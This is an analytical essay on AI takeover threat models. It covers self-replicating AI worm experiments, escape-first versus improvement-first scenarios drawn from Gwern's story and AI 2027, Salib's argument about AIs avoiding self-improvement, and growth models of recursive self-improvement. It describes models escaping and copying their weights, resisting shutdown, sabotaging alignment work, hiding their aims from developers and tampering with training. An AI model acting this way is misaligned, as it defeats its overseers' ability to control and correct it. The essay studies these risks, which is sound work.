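Defenders have other advantages that do not depend on AI. They can divide a network into sections, require a fresh login for each connection, and wipe an infected machine. In Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds*, outside experts also said that copying a large model, which means moving hundreds of gigabytes through a monitored company network, would probably attract attention. Air and colleagues reply that such transfers are routine where people work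 with AI models. They add that each replication took 30 to 60 minutes, whereas companies take a median of 10 days to detect an intrusion. That comparison favours the attacker only if a worm is about as hard to notice as an ordinary intrusion.

The experts who spoke to Live Science were more worried about criminals using AI agents than about models escaping on their own. The possibility of criminal use makes harm from self-replicating agents more likely, because it requires neither a misaligned model nor one that can get past a frontier developer's security. The commenter who considered AI-driven worms a negligible risk compared with the research at leading companies still gave a 20% chance that they would appear by the end of 2026, and an 80% chance of seeing them in the wild by the end of 2027.

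### From laboratory networks to defended ones

Suppose that a copy can try *n* machines before someone removes it. A fraction *v* of them are vulnerable and able to host another copy, and the attack succeeds on a fraction *s* of those. Each copy then produces on average

*R* = *n* × *v* × *s*

new copies. The population grows if *R* is above one and shrinks if it is below one.

The two experiments mainly provide evidence about *s*. Every target was vulnerable, so *v* was effectively one, and nobody was trying to remove the copies, so only time limited *n*. Air and colleagues also told the agent which server to attack and made sure that server had suitable GPUs. They think the main obstacle is probably finding such servers on the internet, which they did not test. If *s* is 33%, the rate for Qwen3.6-27B, and one reachable machine in a thousand is suitable, a copy would have to try about 3,000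 machines before its removal just to replace itself. The one-in-a-thousand figure is only an illustration, and it could be too low for the Toronto worm, which can also use devices without a GPU.

Active defences would probably lower all three numbers. The Toronto network had no antivirus software, active firewall or monitoring of individual machines, and every machine could reach every other. Palisade's targets lacked similar protections and stored login details where real web applications rarely keep them. Futurism's *Be Fruitful and Multiply* quotes Jamieson O'Reilly, an offensive security specialist, who compared such test environments to "soft jelly".

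In TechTarget's *Researchers build autonomous AI worm that can reason and adapt*, the security officer Trevor Horwitz argued that real company networks are harder to spread through because they are messy, with inconsistent configurations, old systems and security tools. Security tools should slow a worm down, but old systems and inconsistent configurations could help it, because they are often the weak points.

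The experiments are therefore good evidence that an AI worm could spread through a poorly defended network, but weak evidence about a well-defended one. They provide even less support for Segerie's claim that nobody could eradicate such agents. Guan and colleagues deliberately left out features that would have helped their worm hide, and neither team tested whether copies could earn money or survive a determined effort to remove them.

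## Whether a system escapes first or improves first

The worms in the Toronto and Palisade experiments spread without becoming more capable. A system that could also improve itself might do so before or after spreading. On one view of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain so much power that people can no longer overrule them, this order matters more than either ability alone.

The argument is that people would have a much better chance of stopping a system that escapes early than one that escapes late, even if both could end up with the same abilities. The early one would have roughly human ability and would need to find money and chips while people hunted for it. The late one may already be better than people at hacking, planning and research when it escapes. Writers on takeover tend to build this view into their scenarios without arguing for it separately.

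### What each order requires

In the **escape-first** order, a system escapes its developer's control while people could still outmatch it, and makes most of its gains afterwards. In the **improvement-first** order, it makes most of its gains on the developer's machines and escapes later. The difference is one of degree, because any escape takes some ability and a system could keep improving after a late escape.

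| At the moment of escape | Escape first | Improvement first |
|---|---|---|
| **Skill** | Enough hacking and engineering ability to get out and keep running | Ability well beyond that of the people trying to stop it |
| **Compute** | Whatever the first outside machine has | Enough to run a model that the developer's chips have already improved |
| **Money** | Probably none, so it has to earn or steal some quickly | Little at first, if it has arranged for someone to host it |
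| **Concealment** | Has to hide its escape and then its growth | Has to hide its aims from the developer for months beforehand |

Concealment may be the hardest requirement to compare. People hunting for an escaped system may not know where it is, but they know what they are looking for. The developer of a system that improves itself without escaping can read its logs, test copies of it and examine its weights, but may not suspect that anything is wrong.

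### An escape before most of the improvement

*It Looks Like You're Trying To Take Over The World* (Gwern, 2022) is a short story about an early escape. A researcher at a company starts an automated search for better learning algorithms and leaves it running overnight. The resulting system, HQU, has live internet access because the company wants it to practise on real websites. During the night its ability jumps, which barely shows on the training graphs, and it begins to model itself as an agent in the world. It then breaks into a badly coded website and copies its weights to the server behind it, without setting off the company's alarms.

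At this point the system, now called Clippy, has the programming skill of the top 1% of people, but it has no money and runs very slowly on its one server. It doesn't know whether anyone has noticed. If nobody has, its best chance is to stay hidden for years, but if somebody has, its only outside copy could soon be gone. Clippy decides to grow quickly in case the company is already looking for it.

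A real system in this position might make the same choice, which would help defenders because fast growth is easier to notice. In the story, the defenders notice too late. Clippy exploits a flaw in a cryptocurrency to steal several hundred million dollars, then spends $50 million an hour on rented computing power, a rate that would use up $500 million in ten hours. It then exploits a flaw in the Linux operating system to gain about a billion usable devices.

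A national laboratory's AI system detects the danger and recommends an immediate shutdown. The staff run the system again to check for a false alarm, but Clippy destroys the site with hijacked drones before they finish. Meanwhile, Clippy's devices train a much larger successor, which matches or surpasses the best humans at almost everything.

The company loses control on the first day, and the largest gain in capability comes during the following week. But an earlier jump during training made the escape possible, so even this story has improvement both before and after the escape. Training the successor on scattered devices would normally take far too long, so Gwern has Clippy discover a method that completes decades of training in days. Without that discovery, Clippy would still be a dangerous worm, but people would have had more time to respond.

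### Improvement before an escape

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) presents its forecast as a story about a fictional company, OpenBrain, which uses each of its models to help build the next. In January 2027, OpenBrain's safety team finds that Agent-2 might be able to survive and copy itself if it escaped. Agent-2 stays inside the company, where it triples the pace of research on algorithms. By September, OpenBrain has Agent-4, and a single copy is better at AI research than any human. The company runs 300,000 copies at about 50 times human thinking speed.

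By then Agent-4 has aims that conflict with the company's. It does not try to escape, because escaping would give up its chance to design the next model, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's aims. If Agent-4 keeps appearing trustworthy, OpenBrain will give it more responsibility and let it design Agent-5.

However, China steals the weights of one OpenBrain model, Agent-2, in February 2027 with an insider's login details. The thieves take about 4% of the model from each of 25 servers, and the active part of the operation takes less than two hours. This is proliferation without a rogue system, because the model passes from one developer to another and does not escape on its own. *AI 2027* includes both this early loss of weights and a later, more dangerous model that stays where it is.

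The theft also lets us compare a copied model with the developer it came from. By August, China has 10% of the world's AI compute and OpenBrain has 20%. Compared with human researchers alone, AI speeds up algorithmic research 10 times in China and 25 times in the United States. In one month, the American side therefore makes 15 more months' worth of ordinary progress than the Chinese side. An escaped model without a government's support would presumably fall behind even faster. These multipliers are the authors' estimates, though, so the comparison follows from their assumptions about compute and doesn't test them.

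*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), by the AI Futures Project, which also produced the earlier scenario, gives Agent-4 a reason to leave. In one ending of the earlier scenario, people shut Agent-4 down and it does not resist. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote that scenario, now considers this a flaw because a system that capable would probably find some way to fight back.

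In the new version, Agent-4 expects that OpenBrain may discover its aims, so it prepares to escape. It treats copying out its own weights as a last resort, because that would leave it with little compute, no alibi if caught and no powerful allies. Instead, it uses its role in the company's cybersecurity to let the next Chinese theft attempt succeed and to hide the evidence. In China it forms an alliance with the leading Chinese model, which is also misaligned.

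The United States then orders OpenBrain to shut Agent-4 down, and the Chinese developer freezes its copies too. Before this second shutdown is complete, Agent-4 sends its weights to cryptocurrency-mining farms and small cloud providers around the world. It later publishes them and offers its services to dozens of governments. More than a dozen countries start using it.

Agent-4 makes nearly all its capability gains before it leaves. Afterwards it gains political and military influence, but it cannot keep pace with a rival American model whose developer is improving it with far more compute. Agent-4 and its Chinese ally estimate they have a 10% chance of taking over and settle for a deal.

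This outcome complicates the claim that a late escape is more dangerous than an early one. Agent-4 is superhuman when it leaves, but it soon faces a stronger opponent because other developers keep improving their models. If the claim is right, the danger must depend on the system's lead over rival systems as well as its lead over people. A system only a few weeks ahead might lose its lead soon after giving up its developer's chips.

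### Gaining power without leaving

A system could also gain power without escaping. In one ending of the original scenario, a committee of company and government officials votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4 despite evidence that it is misaligned. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4 and help it gain resources. OpenBrain uses Agent-5 inside the company, where it shows the committee what it could do for profits and national defence if it had more freedom. The committee agrees to give it more freedom, and senior officials come to depend on its advice.

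Agent-5 could attempt an open coup, but people might still be able to switch it off, so it works through ordinary politics. Through a series of decisions to trust it with more, people probably lose their last realistic chance of control at the end of 2027, before OpenBrain releases Agent-5 to the public in 2028. Tighter protection of the weights would not have helped, because Agent-5 doesn't need to escape.

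An escaped system has to obtain for itself what Agent-5 receives from its developer. It might earn money by undercutting AI companies on price or by doing work that they refuse to do, such as cybercrime. It might also be more productive than a company's own misaligned models, which have little reason to do their best for it. Even so, it would probably have much less money than a leading company, and money alone would not give it control of factories or armed forces. It would still need something else, such as a government willing to protect it, a much stronger successor or a weapon that could cause mass casualties.

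A system that stays also lacks physical power at first, but it has a more direct route to a stronger successor because it could influence the next training run, which the company would pay for. In a hidden loop, it might train a larger model than the company had planned.

The system would have to satisfy the people who check its work and also solve its own alignment problem, because a more capable successor could have different aims and turn against it. Researchers catch Agent-4 while it is working on this problem. When they add random noise to copies of it, the copies do better on some alignment tasks, as if Agent-4 had been using part of its ability to sabotage those tasks. Tools that examine its internal activity also raise warnings.

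None of this evidence is conclusive, and a Chinese rival is only two months behind, so some executives argue for carrying on. This path would therefore be harder for a system to follow at a company willing to stop on uncertain evidence.

### What the scenarios cannot prove

Sienicki and Sienicki argue that each step toward a catastrophe needs its own evidence. The replication experiments, for example, make the early spread of a worm more believable, but they are not evidence that a billion hacked devices could train a superhuman successor.

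A long story also combines many uncertain steps. Gwern's plot needs an unnoticed jump in ability, a failed alarm, a flaw in a cryptocurrency, a flaw in Linux and a much better training method. If each had an independent 50% chance, all five would occur together about 3% of the time. The chance that an early escape leads to takeover by any route could still be higher, because a different theft could supply the money and a different software flaw could supply the machines.

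The *AI 2027* team drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which people play out a crisis, and on comments from more than 100 people. Even so, three months after publication, the team changed its median date for an AI system that surpasses the best human programmers to a year and a half later. The team also compares guessing a superhuman AI's strategy to predicting the moves of a much better chess player. That problem is especially serious here because whether such a system escapes or improves first depends on when it would decide to leave.

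The two forecasts are not separate evidence that systems will improve first, because the second borrows Agent-4 and the timeline from the first, and some of the same people helped to write both. The second forecast's lead author chose an ending in which the deal holds, partly because that was easier to model. He was surprised by how closely it resembled the first forecast's more hopeful ending, and could not tell whether this reflected something real or a lack of imagination.

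### Assumptions and interventions

The likely order depends partly on takeoff speed, which is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Suppose that *W* months pass between the first model that could survive outside and the first that could outmatch the people trying to contain it. If the chance of an escape is *h* in each month, the chance of at least one early escape is

1 − (1 − *h*)<sup>*W*</sup>.

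In the original AI 2027 scenario, Agent-2 reaches the first point in January 2027 and Agent-4 reaches the second in September, so *W* is about eight months. If *h* were 2%, the chance of an early escape would be 15%. AI 2027 describes progress up to five times slower or faster during 2027 as plausible. With the same *h*, a *W* of 40 months would raise the chance to 55%, and a *W* of 1.6 months would lower it to 3%. The 2% figure is only an illustration, and the real chance would probably change as models and security improved.

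| | Escape first | Improvement first | No escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Takeoff speed** | Slow, so there is a long period in which a model could escape but not outmatch people | Fast, so that period is short | Fast enough that staff approve work they cannot check |
| **Weight security** | Weak | Strong at first, but later under the model's influence | Makes little difference |
| **Compute** | Spread among many owners who make few checks | Mostly held by developers, with some willing hosts elsewhere | Mostly held by a developer that trusts the model |
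| **Where people could intervene** | At the upload, on the first outside machine, or when it buys compute | Before the model gains influence over security or has reason to expect a shutdown | Before it helps train a successor or gains authority over important decisions |

Measures against one order of events can make another more likely. Better weight security lowers *h*, but a misaligned model that cannot escape may spend longer in a position to influence its successor. In the AI 2027 scenario, OpenBrain reaches the third of five security levels defined by RAND, a research organisation. This level should protect the weights from insiders and leading criminal groups, but not from governments, and China steals Agent-2. A higher level might have prevented that theft, but it would offer less protection once Agent-4 was working on security and could let thieves in. Developers would therefore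 need safeguards that the model could not alter.

Slowing development has a similar drawback. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal for a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China, which would spread the development of superintelligence over many years, perhaps ten, instead of one. This would give people more time to discover a model's aims before they relied on it for research, but models able to survive outside could also exist for much longer. If *W* grew to ten years and *h* stayed at 2%, the chance of an early escape would be 91%. To keep it at 15%, developers would have to cut the monthly chance from 2% to about 0.14%. A slowdown would need to include much better security for existing models as well as limits on new ones.

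Intervening also gets harder with time. On the first night of Gwern's story, the owner of one server could have stopped Clippy by wiping the machine. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the United States tries to stop other countries from hosting Agent-4. It offers them a share of its AI compute if they let inspectors into their large data centres, but many refuse. The treaty that follows requires governments to shut down about 90% of the world's AI compute for several months, and Agent-4 still keeps a share of the final settlement.

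## Whether an AI would choose to improve itself

In *AI 2027*, Agent-4 tries to design a successor that will share its aims. Salib argues that if a real system found it couldn't do this, it would have good reason not to build the successor, because a more capable AI with different goals would threaten the system just as it would threaten people. Most accounts of AI risk instead assume that an AI would improve itself if it could. "If AIs can improve themselves, they probably will," according to *Won't AIs fix their own flaws as they get smarter?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*.

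If Salib is right, proliferation would be the more likely hazard when a misaligned system could choose between copying and improving itself. He uses words such as "fear" and "want" loosely. His argument requires only that a system act as if it had goals and could plan to achieve them.

### Why a successor could be a threat

The standard case for fearing advanced AI has three premises: alignment is hard, greater ability does not bring better goals, and almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gather resources and protect itself. None of these depends on who builds the system, so Salib thinks they apply equally to an AI that builds another AI.

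Nobody has a formula for what people value. An AI does have an objective function, the formula that scored its behaviour in training, and could give it to its successor. But the successor might not share the AI's goals, because the goals a system learns can differ from the formula, a problem known as goal misgeneralisation. Salib describes an experiment in which an AI earned points for opening chests, each of which needed a key. Chests always outnumbered keys in training, so every key was useful. When the researchers then provided twice as many keys as chests, the AI still collected them all, although it needed only half.

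Salib imagines an AI trained to make paper clips that has learned to value bending metal. It trains a successor with the same objective function, but the successor discovers that casting is faster and learns to value casting instead. The successor makes more paper clips, but it fails by the first AI's standards and competes with it for metal. To prevent this, the first AI would have to find its own goals among billions of weights and pass them on, which people do not know how to do either.

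An AI that retrained its own weights would face the same risk. One commenter suggested that an AI could make gradual changes and restore a backup if its goals shifted. Salib replied that the changed system would try to keep its new goals, so it would not restore the backup. A backup would therefore help only if something other than the changed system decided when to use it.

### The order in which three abilities emerge

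Salib's conclusion depends on the order in which a system gains three abilities: to improve itself, to recognise the risk of doing so, and to align the result with its own goals.

| Order of emergence | What the AI does | Danger to people |
|---|---|---|
| Improve, recognise, align | Improves until it recognises the risk, then pauses until it can align a successor | Moderate |
| Improve, align, recognise | Improves without pausing | High |
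| Recognise, improve, align | Waits until it can align a successor | Low |
| Recognise, align, improve | Waits until it can both align and improve | Low |
| Align, recognise, improve | Improves as soon as it can | High |
| Align, improve, recognise | Improves as soon as it can | High |

Early alignment is dangerous here because the AI is aligning successors with its own goals, which people might reject.

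Salib considers the third order by far the most likely, because systems usually gain easier abilities first. To recognise the risk, an AI has to understand that it has goals and that a more capable system might have different ones. To improve itself, it also has to be good at advanced AI research. Alignment is harder still, because there seem to be many more ways to build a capable AI than to build one that is both capable and aligned. Salib therefore predicts that progress will plateau at roughly human ability, "at least if AIs have their way", which would give people a chance to solve alignment first.

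He adds that the last three orders would be less dangerous than they look. Those orders are likely only if alignment is easier than improving AI. In that case people, who can already improve AI, should be able to solve alignment soon. This assumes that alignment is about equally hard for people and AI. An AI with simple goals and full access to its own training process might align a successor with itself more easily than people could align one with themselves.

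The "moderate" rating for the first order is also uncertain. If improvement were fast, a system could go well beyond human ability during even a short delay in recognising the risk.

### Whether copying avoids the problem

A system that doesn't understand its own goals could still reproduce them by copying its weights exactly, but it could not count on a successor it trained to have the same goals.

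However, copies with the same goals may still compete. If an AI's goal is to bend as much metal as it can itself, its copy will try to bend as much as the copy can. Salib expects such self-referential goals to be common because training usually rewards a system for what it does, not for what happens elsewhere.

Suppose the original could bend 100 tonnes alone and would split the work equally with a copy. If the original cares about the total, a copy is worthwhile once the two can bend more than 100 tonnes together. If it cares only about its own output, the combined total must exceed 200 tonnes. A self-referential goal also weakens the usual argument that a system would copy itself to survive a shutdown, because the copy's later work would not count towards the original's goal.

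Copies can also differ in their situations. A language model's behaviour depends on its instructions and recent history as well as its weights, so a copy told to defend a network would work against one told to break into it. Copies that spent months apart might gather different memories or fine-tune themselves differently. Salib also points out that large groups, such as companies and governments, often act in ways that diverge from their members' goals.

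A commenter on his essay suggested that an AI could delete each copy after a short time and stop it from copying itself. This might work inside a data centre, where the original could keep track of its copies. It would be much harder with copies on strangers' computers, and the AI would lose most of the benefits of proliferation if its copies were short-lived and could not reproduce.

### Why a system might improve itself anyway

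Salib notes that GPT-4 could explain the standard arguments about AI risk and apply them to AIs that build other AIs. But a model that can explain a danger in conversation might still overlook it while doing an engineering task. For example, an agent told to make a program run faster has no obvious reason to consider whether the program will later train the agent's replacement.

A system might also recognise the risk and accept it. Suppose a successor that shared its goals would achieve *G* times as much as the system could, while one with different goals would achieve nothing it valued. Let *p* be the chance that the goals carry over, and *s* the chance that the system would survive to pursue them if it did not improve. On average, improvement pays if

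*pG* > *s*.

If *G* is two, *p* has to exceed 50% when the system is sure to survive, but only 5% when its chance of survival is 10%. A system that expects its developer to replace it soon therefore has less to lose. Salib observes that people are likely to stop running obsolete models and considers this a reason for AIs to obstruct research on better ones. It could also be a reason for a system to risk creating a successor of its own.

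Competition could have a similar effect. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models two parties that each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. He has companies and countries in mind, but rival AIs might face a similar choice. Each party that starts gains 1 and causes expected damage *r* to both. If the damage adds up, the outcome depends on *r*:

- Below one half, both parties start and both benefit.
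- Between one half and one, each does better by starting whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had started. This is a prisoner's dilemma.
- Above one, each does better by holding back.

The result changes if two attempts are no more dangerous than one. When *r* is 1.5, a party that holds back while the other starts loses 1.5, but it loses only 0.5 if it starts too. If neither starts, neither loses anything. Holding back is therefore a party's best choice only if it expects the other to hold back too.

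Salib thinks AIs might coordinate better than people because there would be few AIs at first, they might be able to show one another their code, and exact copies might be able to predict one another's choices. A respondent to *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, a later essay with a similar argument, expected AIs to fall into the same race as people. The AIs might reason that another company's AI would go ahead anyway, and developers' incentives would favour AIs that believed their alignment methods worked. Another respondent replied that people race partly because they are unsure about the danger, and that more capable AIs would be less unsure.

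A system could also try to limit the risk by improving in small steps. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* suggests that AIs of roughly human ability might first build a slightly more capable successor that they could still trust. One respondent to *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* thought this would be fairly easy for an AI as good at research as a top human, because it could choose its own training material and experiment with the process that had already given it its goals. Salib accepts that some changes, such as faster processors, carry less risk, but he expects smaller gains from them.

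Small risks can add up over repeated self-improvement. If each step has a 99% chance of preserving a system's goals, the chance that they survive 50 steps is about 61%. But if each step also increases what the system can achieve by 10%, its expected achievement after 50 steps is about 71 times its starting level, even if any change of goals counts as a total loss. A system that maximised its expected achievement would therefore continue, while a more cautious one might stop.

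The 2026 survey *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* reviews proofs that idealised agents preserve their goals under certain conditions, but it describes goal preservation as still an open problem for systems based on language models that go through many updates. An update can also change how a system chooses and approves the next one, so each generation needs checking again.

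### When the developer decides

Salib's argument matters much less if the AI has no say in whether it is improved. Salib said in a podcast interview, *Peter Salib on AI Self-Improvement* (Rozenshtein, Salib and Patja, 2024), that leading companies were deliberately building systems to help improve AI. By November 2026, according to Conitzer, AI companies were starting to pursue recursive self-improvement, and one start-up, Recursive, was "all in". Salib acknowledges that people could waste any pause by building superhuman AI themselves. Continued progress therefore makes his predicted plateau less reassuring, but doesn't refute the prediction.

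This limits the argument most for sanctioned loops, in which a developer has a misaligned model work on its successor. The model may have good reason to avoid the work, but the developer can train it to comply or use a different model. In the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research*, one participant doubted that training would remove refusals so easily, because a model that could tell training from real work might learn to comply only in training.

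A model could also hide its opposition. Salib suggests AIs might stall human research by corrupting data, adding bugs or producing false results. Such sabotage could slow self-improvement that the developer had approved, but it would also mean the developer had lost control of its research.

The model might also try to influence its successor. Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a story about a misaligned AI called Sable. In SuperSummary's summary of the book, Sable finds that further training would change its goals and that it isn't clever enough to redesign itself by hand, but its developer will train it again the next day. A passage quoted in AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes how Sable might repeat a thought many times while solving maths problems, so that training would make the thought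 more common in later versions. A model in a sanctioned loop might similarly respond to the risk Salib describes by tampering with the next training run.

His argument is stronger for an escaped system or one running a hidden loop, because nobody is ordering it to improve. Such a system might stay at its current ability for some time, though the threat of discovery would give it a reason to risk improving itself.

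Developers could try to build AI systems that pass restraint on to their successors. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers a system that would help build a successor only if the successor kept certain guarantees, including a refusal to help build any further successor without them. It expects this to be extremely difficult. It also warns that the method would probably make a system's goals harder to change, which people may need to do to prevent accidents.

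### Evidence from present models

Experiments so far provide little evidence about whether a capable AI would avoid building a successor. Conitzer asked a model to train the largest language model it could, and then to improve the result. The model did both with no further help. But the new model was far weaker than the one that built it and posed no threat to it, so even a cautious system might have done the same.

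*Alignment Pretraining* (2026) comes closer with a test in which a model imagines designing its successor. The model must choose whether to align the successor with an official specification, even if the model's own preferences are lost, or secretly align it with the model's own values. The test concerns whose goals the successor should have, and neither option lets the model refuse to build it.

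In the experiment where Claude 3 Opus copied out its weights before an expected retraining, the conditions were artificial, but the result fits the idea that a system might copy itself to protect its current goals. Some evidence also suggests that goals could drift. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* cites a 2026 study by Sahoo and colleagues in which measures related to alignment shifted over a limited series of updates.

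Participants in the discussion of *AIs should also refuse to work on capabilities research* also described tabletop exercises. In one, all the AIs were misaligned and refused to improve themselves rapidly because they did not expect to control the result. But people played the AIs, so the exercise is evidence that people find Salib's reasoning persuasive, not that a model would act on it.

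## How fast a system could improve inside a developer

If a misaligned system helps build its successor, the danger depends partly on how quickly each round of improvement follows the last. A company whose models improve at a steady pace has time to test each one before relying on it. If progress keeps accelerating, the tests may be out of date by the time the company finishes them.

A round begins with an idea, such as a better way to filter training text. Researchers try it on small models, which take less compute to train, then retest promising ideas on larger ones. The changes that still work go into the next full training run. After testing the new model, the company can use it for research, where it may have better ideas or make fewer mistakes. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) cites an early example, a Google DeepMind agent called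 AlphaEvolve that found ways to cut the training time of language models by 1%.

Economists often measure this kind of progress as algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers need half as much training compute to reach a given level of capability. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute needed to predict text as well as GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 per year. Human researchers did most of the work behind that gain. The dispute is over how the rate will change when AI does more of the research.

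### A simple growth model

Let *A* stand for software capability, meaning the amount of research that AI can do on a fixed set of chips. Suppose AI does all the research, so that doubling *A* doubles the research effort. The growth rate of *A* is then

*g* = *k* × *A*<sup>(λ − β)</sup>.

Here λ is the return to research effort, β is the rate at which ideas get harder to find, and *k* is a constant that depends on how much compute the researchers have. Each time *A* doubles, the extra effort multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>λ</sup>, while the greater difficulty divides it by 2<sup>β</sup>. The next doubling therefore takes 2<sup>(β − λ)</sup> times as long as the last. The table gives three cases in which β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year.

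| λ | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 times | 5.8 years |
| 1.0 | The same | 10 years |
| 0.8 | 1.15 times | 20.2 years |

Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as capable. A fairly small difference in λ determines whether that takes six years or twenty. When λ is 1.2, the doublings shorten so fast that the formula predicts infinitely many within 7.7 years. Something would have to stop the process before then, so the formula can describe only the start of an acceleration.

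Ideas get harder to find because researchers can use each one only once. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already made, which are removing duplicated text from training data and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training data. Like Tadepalli, Whitfill and Wu assume that λ cannot exceed one, because people or AIs working in parallel repeat some of one another's work. Under that assumption, progress accelerates only if β is even lower than λ.

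### Experiments and chips

The simple model leaves out experiments. A company with a million extra AI researchers could produce many more ideas, but a training run would take just as long on the same chips. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs. The rest went to experiments and other training that did not directly produce a released model.

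*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) offers a way to add this limit, although it deals with technology in general. It divides research effort into thinking and physical inputs, and gives thinking a weight of about 0.7, based on labour's share of research spending. If AI increases only the thinking, the exponent in the growth model falls from λ − β to 0.7λ − β. With λ at 1.2 and β at 1, each doubling then takes 1.12 times as long as the last, so progress slows instead of speeding up.

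The weight may be lower in AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that salaries were about a third of the cost of training models. With a weight of one third, each doubling would take about 1.5 times as long as the last.

These figures assume that research labour can substitute for compute to a moderate degree, which economists measure as the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above one, enough extra labour can make up for a fixed supply of chips. If it is below one, the supply of chips limits research, however many researchers there are.

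People who expect a high elasticity argue that better researchers waste fewer experiments by choosing more promising ideas, designing more careful tests and learning more from small models. Sceptics reply that someone eventually has to test an idea at large scale, because a change that helps a small model may do nothing for a big one.

Whitfill and Wu tried to settle the matter with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages over that period, so they examined how far the companies shifted from staff to chips. In one analysis, they counted all research compute. In the other, they counted the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. These experiments become more expensive as the models grow.

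| | All research compute | Near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| **Estimated elasticity** | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| **Standard error** | 0.34 | 0.18 |
| **Relation to labour** | Labour can replace compute | Labour cannot replace experiments |
| **Condition for explosive growth** | λ greater than β | β below zero, so that ideas get easier to find |

The second estimate is below zero, which is impossible in Whitfill and Wu's model, but it is statistically indistinguishable from zero. They consider an explosion plausible in the first case and fairly implausible in the second. If ideas got easier to find, a fixed number of human researchers could already cause an explosion without AI.

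Neither estimate is reliable. Both rest on only 27 observations, one per company per year. Whitfill and Wu also had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute. Any other constant ratio would give the same estimates, but if the true ratio changed over time, both could be wrong. The second is especially at risk, because assuming a constant ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

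The first estimate also has a problem. If total research compute were the right measure, accounting for the size of the companies' training runs should not have changed the result, but the result changed completely. The study therefore gives some reason to take the bottleneck seriously, but it doesn't show how severe the bottleneck is.

### The condition for self-sustaining acceleration

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress, with no growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Full automation of research does not guarantee it, because ideas could get harder faster than the automated researchers improve. In their model, progress accelerates if the product of three quantities is greater than one:

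- the return to research, which is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research inputs
- the response of research effort to AI capability
- the response of AI capability to algorithmic efficiency.

They estimate the first quantity at about one, because efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They estimate the third at about 6.5, measuring capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research organisation Epoch AI uses to put many benchmarks on one scale. The second quantity therefore has to exceed 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means that each extra point on the index has to make research about 15% more productive. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from Opus 4.7 to Opus 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

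Actual gains appear to be smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no clear evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported a fourfold gain from using Claude. Even if they were right, which Cunningham and colleagues doubt, that is only about 9% per point, compounded. Meeting the threshold across all 16 points would have required more than a ninefold gain.

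That conclusion is sensitive to the figure for algorithmic efficiency. The next table shows the threshold recalculated for three published estimates that Cunningham and colleagues list, with their other numbers unchanged.

| Growth in efficiency per year | Return to research | Gain needed per ECI point |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 0.83 | 18% |
| 3 times | 1.0 | 15% |
| 10 times | 2.1 | 7% |

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, a gain of 9% a point would already be enough. But if Claude only doubled productivity, the gain would be about 4% a point, which is below the threshold in every row. Twofold is the top of the range that technical workers reported in a 2026 METR survey. Research inputs may also be growing faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.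 Faster growth in inputs would lower the return to research and raise the threshold.

An average over 16 points could also hide a recent rise. Cunningham and colleagues think the effect has been growing, because the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future.

Tadepalli, who published the most recent of these estimates on 27 October 2026, also finds that efficiency is the main uncertainty. He separates it from capability, which in his model means the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. More efficient AI eventually has to wait for people to finish the remaining tasks, just as no number of first-year computer science students could do the work of one exceptional researcher. More capable AI, however, has to spread the same compute over more tasks. Acceleration can sustain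 itself only if both efficiency and capability improve fast enough.

Tadepalli expresses each as a return that has to exceed one. His central estimates are 3.45 for capability (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22) and 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew values at random from the ranges of uncertainty, an acceleration followed in 49% of cases. It followed in none of the fifth of cases with the slowest growth in efficiency and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

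Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute needed for experiments and training, so the 49% figure is not the overall chance of an intelligence explosion. Adding limits on that compute could only make an explosion harder. A return of 1.07 also gives only weak acceleration. In the long run, the growth rate would rise by about 5% each time cumulative research doubled.

An acceleration could also be short or narrow. Suppose two processes each account for half the cost of training, and AI can improve only one of them. Then the total cost can fall by at most half, however much AI improves that process. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt. They think AI will probably improve first at tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as making code run faster, and may improve much less at others. A system could then become superhuman at programming while its ability to plan in unfamiliar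 situations improved slowly.

### The reproduction number

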